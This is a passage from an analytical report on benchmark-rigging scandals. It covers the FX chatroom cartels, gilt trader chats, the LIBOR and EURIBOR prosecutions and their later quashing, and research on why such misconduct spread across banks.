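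These are only four examples, and the FCA chose them, but they suggest that pushing the rate at the last moment was an expensive way to make money. Information rivals disclosed beforehand may have been worth more, because a dealer could use it to decide when to trade early.

### Getting into the room

Many of these chatrooms were "persistent", meaning that a conversation could run for weeks or months. A new member could read the whole record. According to the FCA, dealers formed tight-knit groups, often around one currency pair, and closely controlled who could join. People called the groups "the players", "the 3 musketeers", "a co-operative" and the "A-team".

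Three of the FCA's notices quote what appears to be the same discussion about admitting a newcomer. In the notice on UBS, a dealer at that bank asked whether the others would be happy to keep sharing information and risk as before. A JPMorgan dealer wondered whether the newcomer would tell the rest of his desk. A Citibank dealer did not want other "numpty's" (fools) in the market to know what the group shared, and asked, "is he gonna protect us like we protect each other".

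The JPMorgan dealer's question is the most revealing, because the newcomer's desk would normally be his team. The members wanted someone who would keep secrets from his colleagues and share his clients' orders with competitors. They used codes for some of those clients, including central banks and pension funds, so that they could discuss the clients' activity without naming them.

Dealers could also return to a chatroom after changing employers. The European Commission found that one dealer had belonged to a chatroom called Sterling Lads before Credit Suisse hired him, and that he rejoined as a Credit Suisse employee knowing what membership involved.

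### What members expected of one another

*Judgment of the General Court (Seventh Chamber) of 23 July 2025* (2025) summarises four unwritten rules that the European Commission found the Sterling Lads followed. Members would meet in the chatroom to exchange information throughout the day. They would not pass it to competitors outside the chatroom. They could use it for their own benefit, but not against the person who had shared it.

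Disclosing a large order would have been foolish without the last rule. A rival who knows that a dealer must sell 200 million pounds at 4 pm can sell first and leave the dealer with a worse price. Each time the other members didn't exploit a disclosure, the dealer who made it had more reason to trust them. An RBS dealer called one group "a 3 way relationship built on immense trust".

Other messages suggest that these expectations amounted to a norm in Bicchieri's sense. According to the Commission, one discussion showed that dealers apologised when they had not acted as the others expected. An apology is good evidence that people think they have broken a rule rather than just missed a chance to make money. The groups also showed approval. After the RBS trade, members of its chatrooms wrote "bravo" and "what a job", and dealers at three rival banks congratulated the UBS dealer after his.

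The Commission inferred the four rules from the chats. It did not hold Credit Suisse liable for them, so the General Court did not need to decide whether the Commission had proved them. Lexxion reported that the Commission's 2019 decisions on two other groups also described a tacit understanding.

### Closed rooms and brokers

In the LIBOR case, anyone whose business mattered to ICAP could ask its brokers for a favour, and a bank that copied Lord Libor's email could help without knowing it. Currency dealers joined chatrooms deliberately, which kept the groups small. A small group could still be enough, because influence in the currency market depended on how much a dealer traded, whereas each LIBOR panel bank had one submission. JPMorgan and one other firm accounted for 41 per cent of the euros bought against dollars during the window in the FCA's example.

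Chatroom members could also see more than Trader A, who couldn't watch Farr talk to other banks, so Farr could pretend to have helped. In a chatroom, a dealer who promised to sell pounds at 4 pm did so in front of the whole group, and members could follow the rate as it moved. The Commission noted that the constant exchange of information let members check whether others were keeping to the rules. Members could still hide things, and Credit Suisse told the court that its dealer had kept most of his order information out of the room.

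The brokers expected commission, bonuses or champagne. The dealers needed side payments less, because every bank with orders in the same direction gained if the fix moved that way. A dealer with the opposite orders could help by matching them elsewhere or by waiting. In the UBS example, one dealer advised another, who had euros to buy, to "go late", when the rate would be lower. That suited both the buyer and the selling banks.

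The two systems were partly connected. On the day of the JPMorgan trade, the bank's partner said he had "the bookies covered", which the FCA took to mean that he was watching the interdealer broker market. Chatrooms also overlapped, as RBS's message to a second group shows. RBS banned its traders from permanent chats with other firms in August 2012, but some used exceptions to the ban.

### Who found what

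The FCA fined the banks for failing to control their currency businesses. It found that weak controls had let dealers share confidential client information and try to move the fixes, alone or with rivals. Dealers had also tried to trigger clients' stop-loss orders, which are instructions to trade if the rate reaches a certain level. Suppose a client wants to buy pounds if the price rises to 1.63 dollars. A dealer can buy pounds below that price, push the rate up to 1.63 and sell them to the client at a profit. An RBS dealer asked a dealer at another firm to help trigger such an order and told him to "HIT IT", because he was "out of bullets" himself.

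The CFTC (2014), the US derivatives regulator, fined the same five banks more than 1.4 billion dollars in total for attempting to manipulate currency benchmarks and for aiding other banks' attempts. In May 2015 the FCA also fined Barclays 284 million pounds for similar failings. It said attempts to manipulate the fix were unacceptable even though this kind of currency trading was unregulated at the time.

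The European Commission applied cartel law and looked at trading in 11 major currencies throughout the day, of which orders at the fix were only one part. Its three cases, with dates from the European Commission (2021), the General Court and DW's *EU fines five banks €1 billion* (2019), took their names from chatrooms:

| Case | Banks | Period | Total fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Way Banana Split (2019) | Barclays, Citigroup, JPMorgan, RBS, UBS | December 2007 to January 2013 | €811 million |
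| Essex Express (2019) | Barclays, MUFG, RBS, UBS | 2009 to 2012 | €257 million |
| Sterling Lads (2021) | Barclays, Credit Suisse, HSBC, RBS, UBS | May 2011 to July 2012 | €344 million, later reduced |

UBS paid nothing in any of the three cases because it had reported the cartels.

The dealers usually logged in for the whole working day, according to Finextra's *Commission fines banks EUR1.07 billion for forex spot fixing*. They told one another about clients' orders, their own positions, and the gap between their buying and selling prices. These exchanges were the core of the Commission's cases, but it found that the dealers coordinated their trading only "occasionally", as Oxford Law Blogs (2021) reported for the Sterling Lads.

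Dealers often coordinated by "standing down". For example, if one dealer had 100 million euros to sell and another was planning to buy, the buyer would wait until the seller had finished. This kept their trades from interfering with each other, and clients lost the benefit of competition between them.

The Commission's decisions are therefore strong evidence that dealers at rival banks shared information for years, but weaker evidence of how often they tried to move the fix. The FCA's notices are better evidence of such attempts, but they describe only one per bank in detail and give no count comparable to the 1,900 requests in the UBS yen case.

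### Where ordinary market talk ends

Dealers had some reason to think regulators tolerated the chatrooms. The Bank of England learned, through a group of chief dealers that met under its auspices, that firms were discussing their net orders in chatrooms and matching them before fixes. The FCA accepted that talking to dealers at other firms was common practice and not wrong in itself, but it held each bank responsible for controlling the risks, whatever the Bank of England knew. Dealers were already expected under industry codes to keep clients' information confidential. In November 2011, an RBS trader asked whether it was proper to share order details with other firms.

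Credit Suisse made the most detailed defence. It refused to settle the Sterling Lads case and argued that much of the talk was "market intelligence", the general information about market conditions that dealers legitimately exchange. By the time the General Court ruled in July 2025, UBS, which had reported the cartel, had taken over Credit Suisse and was defending it in the case.

The General Court defined market intelligence as, in essence, general and anonymous observations about the state of the market. A remark that the pound looked weak would presumably qualify. But when the Credit Suisse dealer wrote that he had just sold 40 million pounds to a large company, he gave the others details that only he and the client should have known. It made no difference that he didn't name the company, because the type of client was useful information in itself. Large companies' orders can help predict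 where the rate is heading.

In May 2012 the dealer revealed that he had a few pounds to sell at the fix, without giving an amount. The court reasoned that even this was useful, because small sales are less likely to move the rate. It also counted against Credit Suisse several conversations in which its dealer had only been able to read what others wrote.

The court found that all chatroom members could use details of larger orders to make better decisions, at the expense of their clients and of competitors outside the room. It rejected Credit Suisse's argument that the only anticompetitive use for those details could have been to trade ahead of the person who shared them.

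The court rejected the Commission's reading of one conversation. On 9 May 2012 the Credit Suisse dealer told a Barclays dealer that his orders to buy were "all filled". The Commission thought this would help the Barclays dealer set prices, but nothing in the chat showed which currencies they meant, and the judges called the theory speculative. The decision included more than 100 other discussions, so this made no difference to the finding. The European Commission said the court cut the fine from 83 million euros to 29 million because of how the Commission had calculated it.

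Under this strict standard, a dealer may discuss the market in general terms and negotiate a real trade with a rival, but may not keep the rival informed about particular orders. The Commission had considered the argument that dealers need to talk because they trade with one another, and concluded that the chats went well beyond what those trades required.

### Bond traders, two at a time

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later applied competition law to much smaller groups. *Anti-competitive arrangements in UK government bonds* describes the CMA's five decisions of February 2025, each about one pair of banks. Individual traders had shared sensitive information about British government bonds (gilts) in one-to-one chatrooms on various dates between 2009 and 2013. Citigroup, HSBC, Morgan Stanley and Royal Bank of Canada agreed to pay 104 million pounds in total. Deutsche Bank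 paid nothing because it had reported its own involvement.

According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the chats concerned three stages in the life of a bond: the government sells gilts to banks at auction, the banks trade them, and the Bank of England sometimes buys them back at another auction. At an auction, a trader who expects a rival to offer 99.80 pounds for a bond may be able to win with 99.81, instead of offering 99.90 to be safe. But the authority did not have to prove that the traders had moved a price.

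The CMA described private conversations on specific dates. It did not allege that the five banks had formed a single cartel, and it described no group with a standing membership like that of the Sterling Lads. The banks still paid large fines, which suggests that a private exchange between competitors can legally count as misconduct even if they have not formed a club with a name and rules.

A case similar to the gilt traders' involved dollar bonds issued by governments, public agencies and international bodies. The General Court upheld the Commission's finding of a cartel in those bonds in 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The banks Crédit agricole and Credit Suisse participated in a cartel* (2024). These markets had no daily fix comparable to the 4 pm currency rate, but traders still had reason to want to know what their rivals were about to do.

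## Which findings stand now that the convictions have been quashed?

Regulators and competition authorities acted mostly against firms, and most of their findings still stand. Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) prosecuted 20 individuals between 2013 and 2019. Lord Leggatt (2025), in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)*, counted seven convictions at trial, two guilty pleas and 11 acquittals. Appeal courts have quashed eight of the nine convictions.

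| Benchmark | Defendants | Original outcome | Later rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yen LIBOR | Tom Hayes | Guilty verdict, 2015 | Supreme Court quashed it in July 2025 |
| Yen LIBOR | Six brokers | Six acquittals, 2016 | None |
| Dollar LIBOR | Six Barclays employees | One guilty plea, three guilty verdicts, two acquittals | Court of Appeal quashed the three verdicts in October 2026 |
| EURIBOR | Six people, including Carlo Palombo | One guilty plea, three guilty verdicts, two acquittals | Supreme Court quashed Palombo's conviction in July 2025, and the Court of Appeal quashed the other three in October 2026 |
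| EURIBOR | One person | Acquittal, 2019 | None |

The remaining conviction is that of Peter Johnson, a former Barclays employee who pleaded guilty in the dollar LIBOR case.

In the rulings that give full reasons, the judges accepted that traders had asked for figures that suited them, but disagreed about what makes a submission false.

### The American ruling of 2022

Matthew Connolly supervised derivatives traders at Deutsche Bank in New York. In November 2005 he emailed the bank's dollar submitter in London to say he would prefer a higher one-month rate, because his traders were due to receive interest at that rate on about 15 billion dollars. The submitter had expected to enter 4.29 per cent but entered 4.295. The other seven submissions that counted that day were all 4.29, so the published rate rose to 4.29063. The effect of a request on the published rate is rarely known this exactly.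 On 15 billion dollars, the increase was worth a little under 8,000 dollars for the month.

A jury convicted Connolly and his colleague Gavin Black in 2018, but a US appeal court reversed the convictions in January 2022. The prosecutors had argued that the LIBOR question had only one right answer, but the appeal judges found that the evidence showed a range of possible answers. They held that a submission was not false, whatever the motive, if Deutsche Bank could have requested, been offered and accepted a loan at that rate. The prosecutors had not shown that the bank couldn't have borrowed at the rates it submitted, so the court acquitted both men.

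Hardly any submission could be false under this test. As Lord Leggatt pointed out, a bank can always borrow at more than the market rate, so an inflated figure would never count as false. Prosecutors would also find it almost impossible to disprove a low figure on a day when nobody was lending. The ruling is therefore little evidence of whether the bank's submitters believed their figures.

The ruling still had wide effects. A US court dismissed the American charges against Hayes in October 2022, according to the law firm BCLP. US courts also overturned other convictions in the scandal, BNN Bloomberg reported. In 2023 the ruling led the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, to send the cases of Hayes and Palombo back to the English Court of Appeal.

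### Why the UK Supreme Court quashed two convictions

English law treats a LIBOR submission as a statement of opinion. A submitter who enters 2.53 per cent is in effect saying that they believe the bank could borrow at that rate. The statement is false if the submitter doesn't believe it, so the same figure could be honest from one person and fraudulent from another.

Hayes admitted trying to influence submissions but denied asking anyone to submit a rate they did not believe. He told the SFO that cash traded at several rates in a morning and that any of them would have been a valid answer. He described his request as "if you've got a choice between 23 and 24, set 23".

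The trial judge did not let the jury decide whether that defence was true. He directed them that, as a matter of law, a figure was not a genuine assessment if the submitter had taken any account of trading advantage, even if the submitter would have chosen the same figure anyway. Hayes had admitted asking for figures that would help his trades, so the jury only had to decide whether he had been dishonest.

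All five Supreme Court judges agreed that this was wrong. What a submitter believed is a question of fact, which the jury decides in a criminal trial. Jurors might well infer from a trading motive that a figure wasn't genuine, but the judge could not draw that inference for them.

The Court of Appeal had repeatedly rejected this argument. In 2024 it added that only the lowest rate available to the bank could be correct. Lord Leggatt replied that a submitter usually had no actual offers to compare. Someone who thinks the bank would have to pay between 2.50 and 2.53 per cent has no reason to assume 2.50.

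The Supreme Court nevertheless saw "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted either man. In Hayes's case, much of it came from his own interviews. Such a jury would have had to weigh evidence like the UBS manager's written estimate of 0.69 per cent, made before the bank submitted 0.67. The manager may not have believed the 0.67 figure, or he may have thought both figures reasonable.

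False offers from brokers fit less easily with Hayes's defence, because they change what a submitter thinks the honest range is rather than helping the submitter choose within it. But a submitter deceived by one may sincerely believe the resulting figure, in which case the submission is not a false statement of opinion, even though the broker has distorted it.

Palombo's trial judge made a similar but milder mistake, along with others. EURIBOR had a code of conduct, which the court treated as a contract under Belgian law. The judge told the jury that taking commercial interests into account breached the code, and that this had always been "the law of England and Wales". In fact, a bank that did so was only breaching its contract. The prosecution never claimed that Palombo had read the code.

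The Supreme Court did not approve of the practice. Lord Leggatt compared a submitter to a teacher who thinks an essay deserves between 75 and 80 marks. It would be wrong for the teacher to choose 80 because the parents have promised money for a high mark. He concluded that the EURIBOR code barred banks from considering their own profit, so a submission could break the code without being a lie. He read the LIBOR definition in the same way, but left open whether it had legal force.

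### The rulings of October 2026

The juries that convicted the other five Barclays defendants had received similar directions. The review commission found nothing to distinguish their cases from those of Hayes and Palombo (CCRC, 2026), and it referred the five cases to the Court of Appeal in January 2026 (Crosby, *Barclays Traders' Rate-Rigging Cases Sent To Court Of Appeal*, 2026). The SFO did not oppose the appeals (ABC News, *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed*, 2026), and on 7 October the court quashed the convictions of Alex Pabon, Jay Merchant, Jonathan Mathew, Philippe Moryoussef and Colin Bermingham, whose sentences had ranged from two to eight years.

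Two days later the court quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, formerly of Deutsche Bank. His case was different because no jury had been misdirected. He had pleaded guilty in 2018, after losing an appeal over what the EURIBOR code allowed. According to Harris-Davison (2026), in *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned*, Bittar argued that he had entered the plea on the wrong legal basis. The court said it would give its reasons later.

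After the Supreme Court ruling, the SFO still considered the convictions of Bittar and Johnson safe, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Bittar's success casts doubt on whether Johnson's conviction is safe, though how much depends on why the court allowed Bittar's appeal.

The SFO also decided not to seek retrials, partly because the defendants had already served their sentences. A jury is therefore unlikely to answer the question that the Supreme Court said the original juries should have decided.

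### What the acquittals show

Juries in Britain and the United States don't give reasons, so we can't be certain why the brokers were acquitted. To convict them, the jury had to be sure that each had dishonestly agreed to help procure false submissions. Terry Farr told the FCA that he often only pretended to help, which suggests one way a jury could acquit a broker without doubting that Hayes had asked for help. The FCA banned Farr three years after his acquittal, but it did not have to meet the criminal standard of proof.

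The three currency dealers acquitted in New York in 2018 were charged with conspiring to fix prices, so prosecutors had to prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt. A juror could accept that the dealers shared orders for years and still doubt that they had agreed to fix a price. The European Commission's currency cases, by contrast, rested mainly on the exchange of information.

In May 2015, Citicorp, JPMorgan, Barclays and RBS agreed to plead guilty in the United States to conspiring to fix the price of dollars and euros. UBS agreed to plead guilty over LIBOR at the same time. The pleas are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a large bank has strong commercial reasons to end a prosecution, whether or not a jury would have convicted its dealers.

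### What the rulings left in place

The criminal appeals did not reopen the cases against firms:

| Authority and subject | What the firms did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FCA on LIBOR: UBS, RBS and ICAP | Settled | Stands |
| FCA and CFTC on currencies: five banks | Settled | Stands |
| US prosecutors: four banks on currencies, UBS on LIBOR | Pleaded guilty | Stands |
| European Commission on yen LIBOR: five banks and RP Martin | Admitted involvement and settled | Stands |
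| European Commission on yen LIBOR: ICAP | Appealed | Five of six findings stand; fine reduced |
| European Commission on currencies: three chatrooms | All settled except Credit Suisse, which appealed | Court upheld the finding against Credit Suisse but reduced the fine |
| European Commission on dollar bonds | Crédit Agricole and Credit Suisse appealed | Court upheld the finding of a cartel |
| Competition and Markets Authority on gilts | Four banks agreed to pay fines | Stands |

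The findings against ICAP and Credit Suisse deserve the most trust, because those firms fought them and judges examined the messages.

The Supreme Court's reasoning does little to undermine any of these cases, because none of them depended on proving that a submitter disbelieved a figure. A competition authority needs to show that rivals coordinated. Two submitters who agreed on a figure could break competition law even if both sincerely thought it reasonable.

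Decisions that relied on the convictions themselves no longer stand. The FCA lifted Palombo's ban from the financial industry and dropped its proceedings against Hayes, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

### The offence created in 2012

The SFO had charged the traders with conspiracy to defraud, a common-law offence that Parliament has never defined. It requires an agreement, an intention to harm someone's economic interests, and dishonest means. In 2002 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, called the offence an "indefensible anomaly" and recommended abolishing it.

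Section 91 of the Financial Services Act 2012 made it an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a false or misleading statement in the process of setting a benchmark, intending someone to use the statement for that purpose. The prosecution doesn't have to prove an agreement or an intention to cause loss, so it can charge a submitter who acted alone. Prosecutors could not use the offence against Hayes or Palombo, because their conduct predated it.

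HSF Kramer called the offence a more targeted tool. But a submission must still be false or misleading, so a defendant could again argue that the figure was an honest choice from a range. Because the offence covers recklessness, that defence may be harder to sustain for a submitter who never considered whether the figure was accurate.

### Common practice and dishonesty

Both sides at the trials agreed that the defendants had tried to influence submissions. Hayes also argued that requests like his were common, that many submitters, traders and brokers thought them legitimate, and that his employers encouraged them. That would come close to a norm in Bicchieri's sense, but Hayes had a strong reason to make these claims because he was on trial.

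Palombo's defence had support from people with less at stake, including Nikolaus Bömcke, the EURIBOR code's main author. He stated that if two rates were equally appropriate, a bank could submit whichever suited it commercially. His statement is good evidence that some insiders accepted the practice, even though the courts read the code differently. It is weaker evidence about requests between rivals, because he was describing how a bank might choose its own figure.

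A norm among traders was no defence to dishonesty. Hayes's judge told the jury to apply the standards of ordinary honest people, even if "many or even all" bankers regarded the conduct as acceptable. Hayes could use market practice only to show that he hadn't realised ordinary people would consider the conduct dishonest. A jury could therefore have properly convicted him even if such a norm existed, and the quashing of his conviction does not prove that it did.

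In its 2024 judgment, since overturned, the Court of Appeal pointed to Hayes's attempts at secrecy and his "frank admissions of dishonesty" in interviews, The Sunday Post reported. The admissions may be unreliable, because he was facing possible extradition to the United States and had agreed to plead guilty in Britain. Secrecy suggests that traders expected outsiders to object, but they could hide a practice from compliance staff while approving of it among themselves. Refusals by other traders, such as the four who turned down wash trades, are better evidence against a norm.

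### Were the traders scapegoats?

The traders' supporters, including the British MP David Davis, argue that a few relatively junior people went to prison for what their industry did openly. The pattern of prosecutions partly supports this. The SFO named 25 people as Hayes's fellow conspirators but prosecuted only six of them, all brokers. Hayes was the only bank employee to stand trial in Britain over yen LIBOR, although the regulator found that 11 managers at UBS alone were directly involved in improper requests across all currencies. Palombo told his first jury that he was a junior trader doing as he was told.

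Prosecutors replied that greed and ambition drove traders like Hayes. Palombo earned 400,000 pounds a year, according to BNN Bloomberg. Doing what colleagues do doesn't excuse fraud. That is a fair answer on individual guilt, but it doesn't explain why the SFO charged so few of the people allegedly involved. The scapegoat argument is strongest as a complaint about selective punishment. It also assumes that the practice was widespread and that managers tolerated it, which is largely what the regulators found.

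## Why did the same misconduct appear at so many firms?

UBS, RBS, Barclays and Rabobank were rivals, each with its own managers and compliance staff, but regulators found that traders at all four asked submitters for figures that suited their trading positions. During the financial crisis, some banks also submitted rates below their real borrowing costs, apparently without agreeing with each other to do so.

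There are at least five possible explanations. They are compatible with one another, but each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Traders responded separately to the same incentives | Most requests stay inside a bank, and banks with no contact behave alike |
| Contacts and brokers recruited other banks | Many requests cross between banks, mostly where traders or brokers are well connected |
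| People took the practice to new jobs | Misconduct starts or grows at a firm after someone arrives from an affected one |
| Banks and traders conformed | Behaviour changes when beliefs about other people's behaviour change |
| Managers and authorities tolerated it | People make requests openly and carry on after warnings |

### The same incentives in every bank

According to InvestmentNews' *Collusion illusion* (2012), some traders told Bloomberg that they had never needed a rival's help. They said they could raise the value of their positions by adjusting their own bank's submissions in small steps. They had a reason to say so, because regulators were still investigating and banks that had colluded faced higher penalties.

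Andrew Verstein, a lecturer at Yale Law School, had no such reason but agreed with them. The British Bankers' Association had claimed that trimming put the rate beyond any single bank's control. Verstein calculated that at least 75 per cent of panel banks could each move the average in the direction they wanted. Traders could therefore have rigged LIBOR without conspiring, but many may have conspired anyway because help made rigging more profitable.

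The Barclays evidence supports the traders better. Of 173 emails asking the bank's submitters to change dollar LIBOR, only 11 came from outside the bank. Between January 2006 and August 2007, Barclays' LIBOR submissions reflected traders' requests more than two-thirds of the time. One trader, whose desk had about $80 billion of contracts about to settle, wanted a submission so low that Barclays would "get kicked out" of the average. Each basis point on that sum was worth about $667,000 at a one-month rate.

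The pattern was different in yen, where more than half of UBS's documented requests went to brokers or other banks. This figure counts requests that UBS's traders sent, while the Barclays figure counts requests that its submitters received, so the two are not strictly comparable. But the gap is so large that outside help probably mattered much more in yen than in dollars.

UBS traders also sought to influence rates in other currencies, mostly without outside help. In 2012 the Financial Services Authority counted more than 115 requests inside the bank about EURIBOR and about LIBOR in sterling, Swiss francs, euros and dollars, at least 90 of them about sterling. UBS hardly needed requests for Swiss franc LIBOR because it routinely rounded its submissions by a quarter to half a basis point in favour of its own positions.

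Until September 2009 the people who chose UBS's dollar LIBOR submissions worked on desks that also traded contracts linked to LIBOR, so a submitter could favour the desk without being asked. In December 2005 a junior administrator explained that a senior manager wanted to keep this arrangement because the desk stood to gain or lose so much from the rate. The arrangement makes the low number of recorded requests about dollar LIBOR misleading. The regulator found only two, and submitters do not seem to have acted on either.

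The CFTC found that Rabobank traders frequently asked for favourable yen LIBOR, dollar LIBOR and EURIBOR submissions, and occasionally for favourable sterling LIBOR submissions. Incentives are therefore the best explanation of why requests inside banks were so common, but they do not explain why a submitter with nothing to gain would help a trader at another bank.

### Recruiting help from outside

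In February 2007 a Barclays trader offered to tell a trader at another bank about a plan to push rates down, provided he could keep it secret. Trader A, the UBS trader at the centre of the yen network, did the same on a larger scale through brokers. But these approaches worked only if someone at the other bank was willing to adjust a figure. Recruitment therefore better explains how misconduct at several banks became coordinated than how it began.

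Some of the people recruited had no stake in the rate. When the submitter who was indifferent to the rate in July 2007 asked for a favour in return, the broker agreed and added, "play the rules". He apparently considered returning favours an obligation.

The psychologists Weisel and Shalvi tested how readily people lie together in *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015). The first player in each pair rolled a die in private and reported a number. The second player saw the report, then rolled in private and reported a number too. If the reported numbers matched, each player received that amount in euros, so a pair of sixes earned them six euros each.

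If both players reported honestly, their die rolls would match one time in six. The pairs reported matches about four-fifths of the time, compared with just over half for people who made both rolls alone. When a lie earned money only for the other player, pairs reported matches about half as often as when both players gained, but still much more often than honest pairs would.

This fits the yen network, where submitters sometimes helped when they had no position of their own, and Trader A used facilitation trades so that his helpers would gain from the same rate as he did. But the players in the experiment risked no punishment and had no clients to harm, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how many bankers would agree to such a deal.

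### Could banks with opposed positions form a cartel?

It is hard to recruit a whole panel one friend at a time, because some banks will always want a higher rate and others a lower one. *Collusive Benchmark Rates Fixing* (Boot, Klein and Schinkel, 2017) explains how a cartel could get round this. The University of Amsterdam publicised these economists' conclusions to counter the view that the scandals involved only rogue traders.

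Suppose Bank A gains 3 million dollars for each basis point that the rate rises, and Bank B loses 1 million. Together they would profit from a rise, but B has no reason to help. If A tells B about the plan in advance, B can do what the economists call front running and buy contracts from outsiders that pay 1.5 million dollars per basis point. B now gains 500,000 dollars per basis point, at the expense of outsiders who didn't know about the plan.

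Trader A solved the same problem by giving up part of his own gain. In the Amsterdam model, banks adjust their positions before the market moves, so outsiders bear more of the cost. The cartel also assigns particular members to justify false submissions by making real transactions at a suitable rate, which costs money.

On some days a member's position may be so large that no figure suits everyone. The banks then submit independently until their interests are close enough again, so the cartel may still exist during a spell of honest submissions. The economists found that every panel bank would want to join the cartel.

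They also warned in 2017 that one reform, letting banks base submissions on a wider range of transactions, might reduce the size of the manipulation but make collusion more frequent. In their 2019 revision, they added that averaging fewer of the middle submissions could also make collusion easier.

So far, investigators have found collusion on a much smaller scale than a panel-wide cartel. The European Commission's yen cases each involved two banks and lasted ten months at most. In the separate EURIBOR case, HSBC took part for only a month. Lexxion's *EURIBOR Cartel* explains that the General Court was not satisfied that HSBC knew of the overall plan, because the bank had received only fragments of information. These cases look more like a series of deals than a continuous cartel, though investigators can only find the deals that left evidence.

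The model is hard to refute from submissions alone, since both coordinated and independent submissions fit it. Records of the banks' positions would be a better test, because members of a cartel that worked this way should have changed their positions in the same direction shortly before they changed their submissions.

### Did people take the practice to new jobs?

Citigroup joined three of the yen cartels after Trader A moved there from UBS, as one would expect if people bring misconduct with them when they change firms. But he did not start the practice at UBS. The Financial Services Authority dated the bank's misconduct from January 2005, before he joined, and it continued after he left.

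After regulators expelled the American retail brokerage Stratton Oakmont, many of its advisers found jobs at other firms, and their new colleagues soon began to commit similar frauds. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015) describes this case but does not rely on it, because dishonest advisers may choose to work at dishonest firms. It studies mergers instead, which give advisers new colleagues they did not choose.

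Suppose two firms merge, and both have branches in Boston and Chicago. The second firm's Boston advisers have a history of fraud, but its Chicago advisers do not. If fraud is contagious, the first firm's Boston advisers should commit more of it after the merger than its Chicago advisers. Comparing branches of the same firm controls for anything that affected the whole firm, including its reasons for merging.

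The researchers examined 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011 and measured fraud by customer complaints that stayed on an adviser's record. Advisers whose new colleagues had an above-average rate of past fraud were 38 per cent more likely to commit fraud in the next three years. Fraud was rare, at 1.8 per cent of advisers after the mergers, so an increase of that size would raise an adviser's risk from, for example, 1.5 per cent to about 2.1 per cent.

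To check that this was not chance, Dimmock and colleagues assigned advisers to random branches of the merged firm and repeated the calculation 5,000 times. The largest effect from these random assignments was less than half the real one. The result was almost the same when they left out supervisors, so lax bosses do not seem to explain it. Weak controls at the acquiring firm's branches do not seem to explain it either, because advisers from both firms were affected to a similar extent.

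The effect also appeared stronger when the new colleagues came from a larger branch, or were similar in age or ethnicity, but the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018) reached the same main conclusion in the version published in the *Journal of Finance*. In *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team*, a summary for managers, Dimmock and Gerken (2018) gave the increase as 37 per cent and estimated that each case of misconduct led to another 0.59 cases through colleagues.

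The merger study is the best evidence that financial misconduct can spread from person to person, and later researchers accept it. *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) lists co-worker influence among the primary factors, alongside an adviser's own characteristics and the firm. But the advisers worked in the same office, whereas yen traders at rival banks mostly dealt with one another by chat and telephone. The study also can't separate learning how to cheat from learning that colleagues approve of it, and only the second would involve a norm in Bicchieri's sense.

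### Lowballing without an agreement

The explanations so far concern traders who wanted to profit from a particular rate. Banks lowballed for a different reason, and they could converge on the practice without contacting each other.

Suppose every bank on a panel can borrow at 2.80 per cent, but all except one submit 2.70. The bank that honestly submits 2.80 appears to be the riskiest on the panel, although it is no weaker than the others. In a crisis, this can frighten lenders and actually weaken the bank. Each bank therefore has a reason to submit roughly what it expects the others to submit.

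Staff at two banks described this problem within two days of each other in April 2008. On 10 April a UBS manager asked why the bank was submitting about 2.71 per cent for three-month dollars when it was paying investors 2.81 per cent. A second manager agreed that UBS should submit the higher figure. The first replied that the bank's treasury department would be furious if UBS was the highest on the panel.

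The next day, a Barclays employee told an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that Barclays was not posting "an honest LIBOR" because an honest figure would draw unwanted attention to the bank. The New York Fed published a transcript of the call in 2012. Nothing in either conversation suggests that the two banks had agreed to do this.

UBS changed its instructions several times. The Financial Services Authority's account allows them to be set beside the events that prompted them:

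| Date | Instruction to submitters | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2007 | "Err on the low side" | Bloomberg reported that UBS's overnight dollar submission had jumped by 65 basis points, which UBS decided was an error |
| 17 April 2008 | Aim for the middle of the panel | *The Wall Street Journal* had questioned the banks' honesty the day before |
| Early June 2008 | Move towards what UBS was paying investors | Journalists' questions and a meeting of the committee that oversaw LIBOR |
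| By 17 June 2008 | Return to the middle | UBS concluded that no other bank was doing the same |

The fortnight in June is especially informative because UBS's behaviour depended on what it thought its rivals were doing, as the conformity explanation predicts. UBS moved closer to its real costs, and on 4 June a manager wrote that it seemed to be the only bank trying to do so. By 18 June a senior manager wanted it "in line with the competition by Friday". It then stayed in the middle of the group until at least December. The regulator found that UBS had acted improperly from at least 17 June by putting its reputation first.

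If every bank aims for the middle, nothing keeps the middle close to the true rate. A panel that starts ten basis points too low can stay there, or it can move all at once. On 17 April 2008, the day after the *Journal* article, UBS and several other banks raised their dollar submissions, and the published rate rose. The article had also reported that the British Bankers' Association would ban banks that submitted false rates.

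Lowballing may have distorted LIBOR more than the traders did. If all sixteen banks on a panel submit rates ten basis points too low, the fix falls by the full ten, far more than two or three banks could usually have managed together. But nobody knows how far the submissions were from the banks' true borrowing costs, because the banks had almost stopped lending to one another. The 2.81 per cent that UBS paid investors was a guide to its borrowing costs, but another bank might have charged it a different rate.

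Lowballing meets half of Bicchieri's definition of a norm, since UBS adjusted its figure to match what it thought other banks were doing. But UBS feared how journalists and lenders would react to an honest submission. Nothing in these exchanges suggests that it expected rival banks to disapprove of one, and they might have had reason to welcome it.

### A model of following the crowd

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) studied choices in which the downside of acting depends on how many others act. His main example was a riot, where the chance of arrest falls as the crowd grows. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before they will. Granovetter stressed that the same reasoning applied to strikes, voting and leaving a dull lecture.

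Suppose a square holds 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. Eventually all 100 join.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people to act, so the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would probably describe the original crowd as a mob and the new one as law-abiding people watching a troublemaker.

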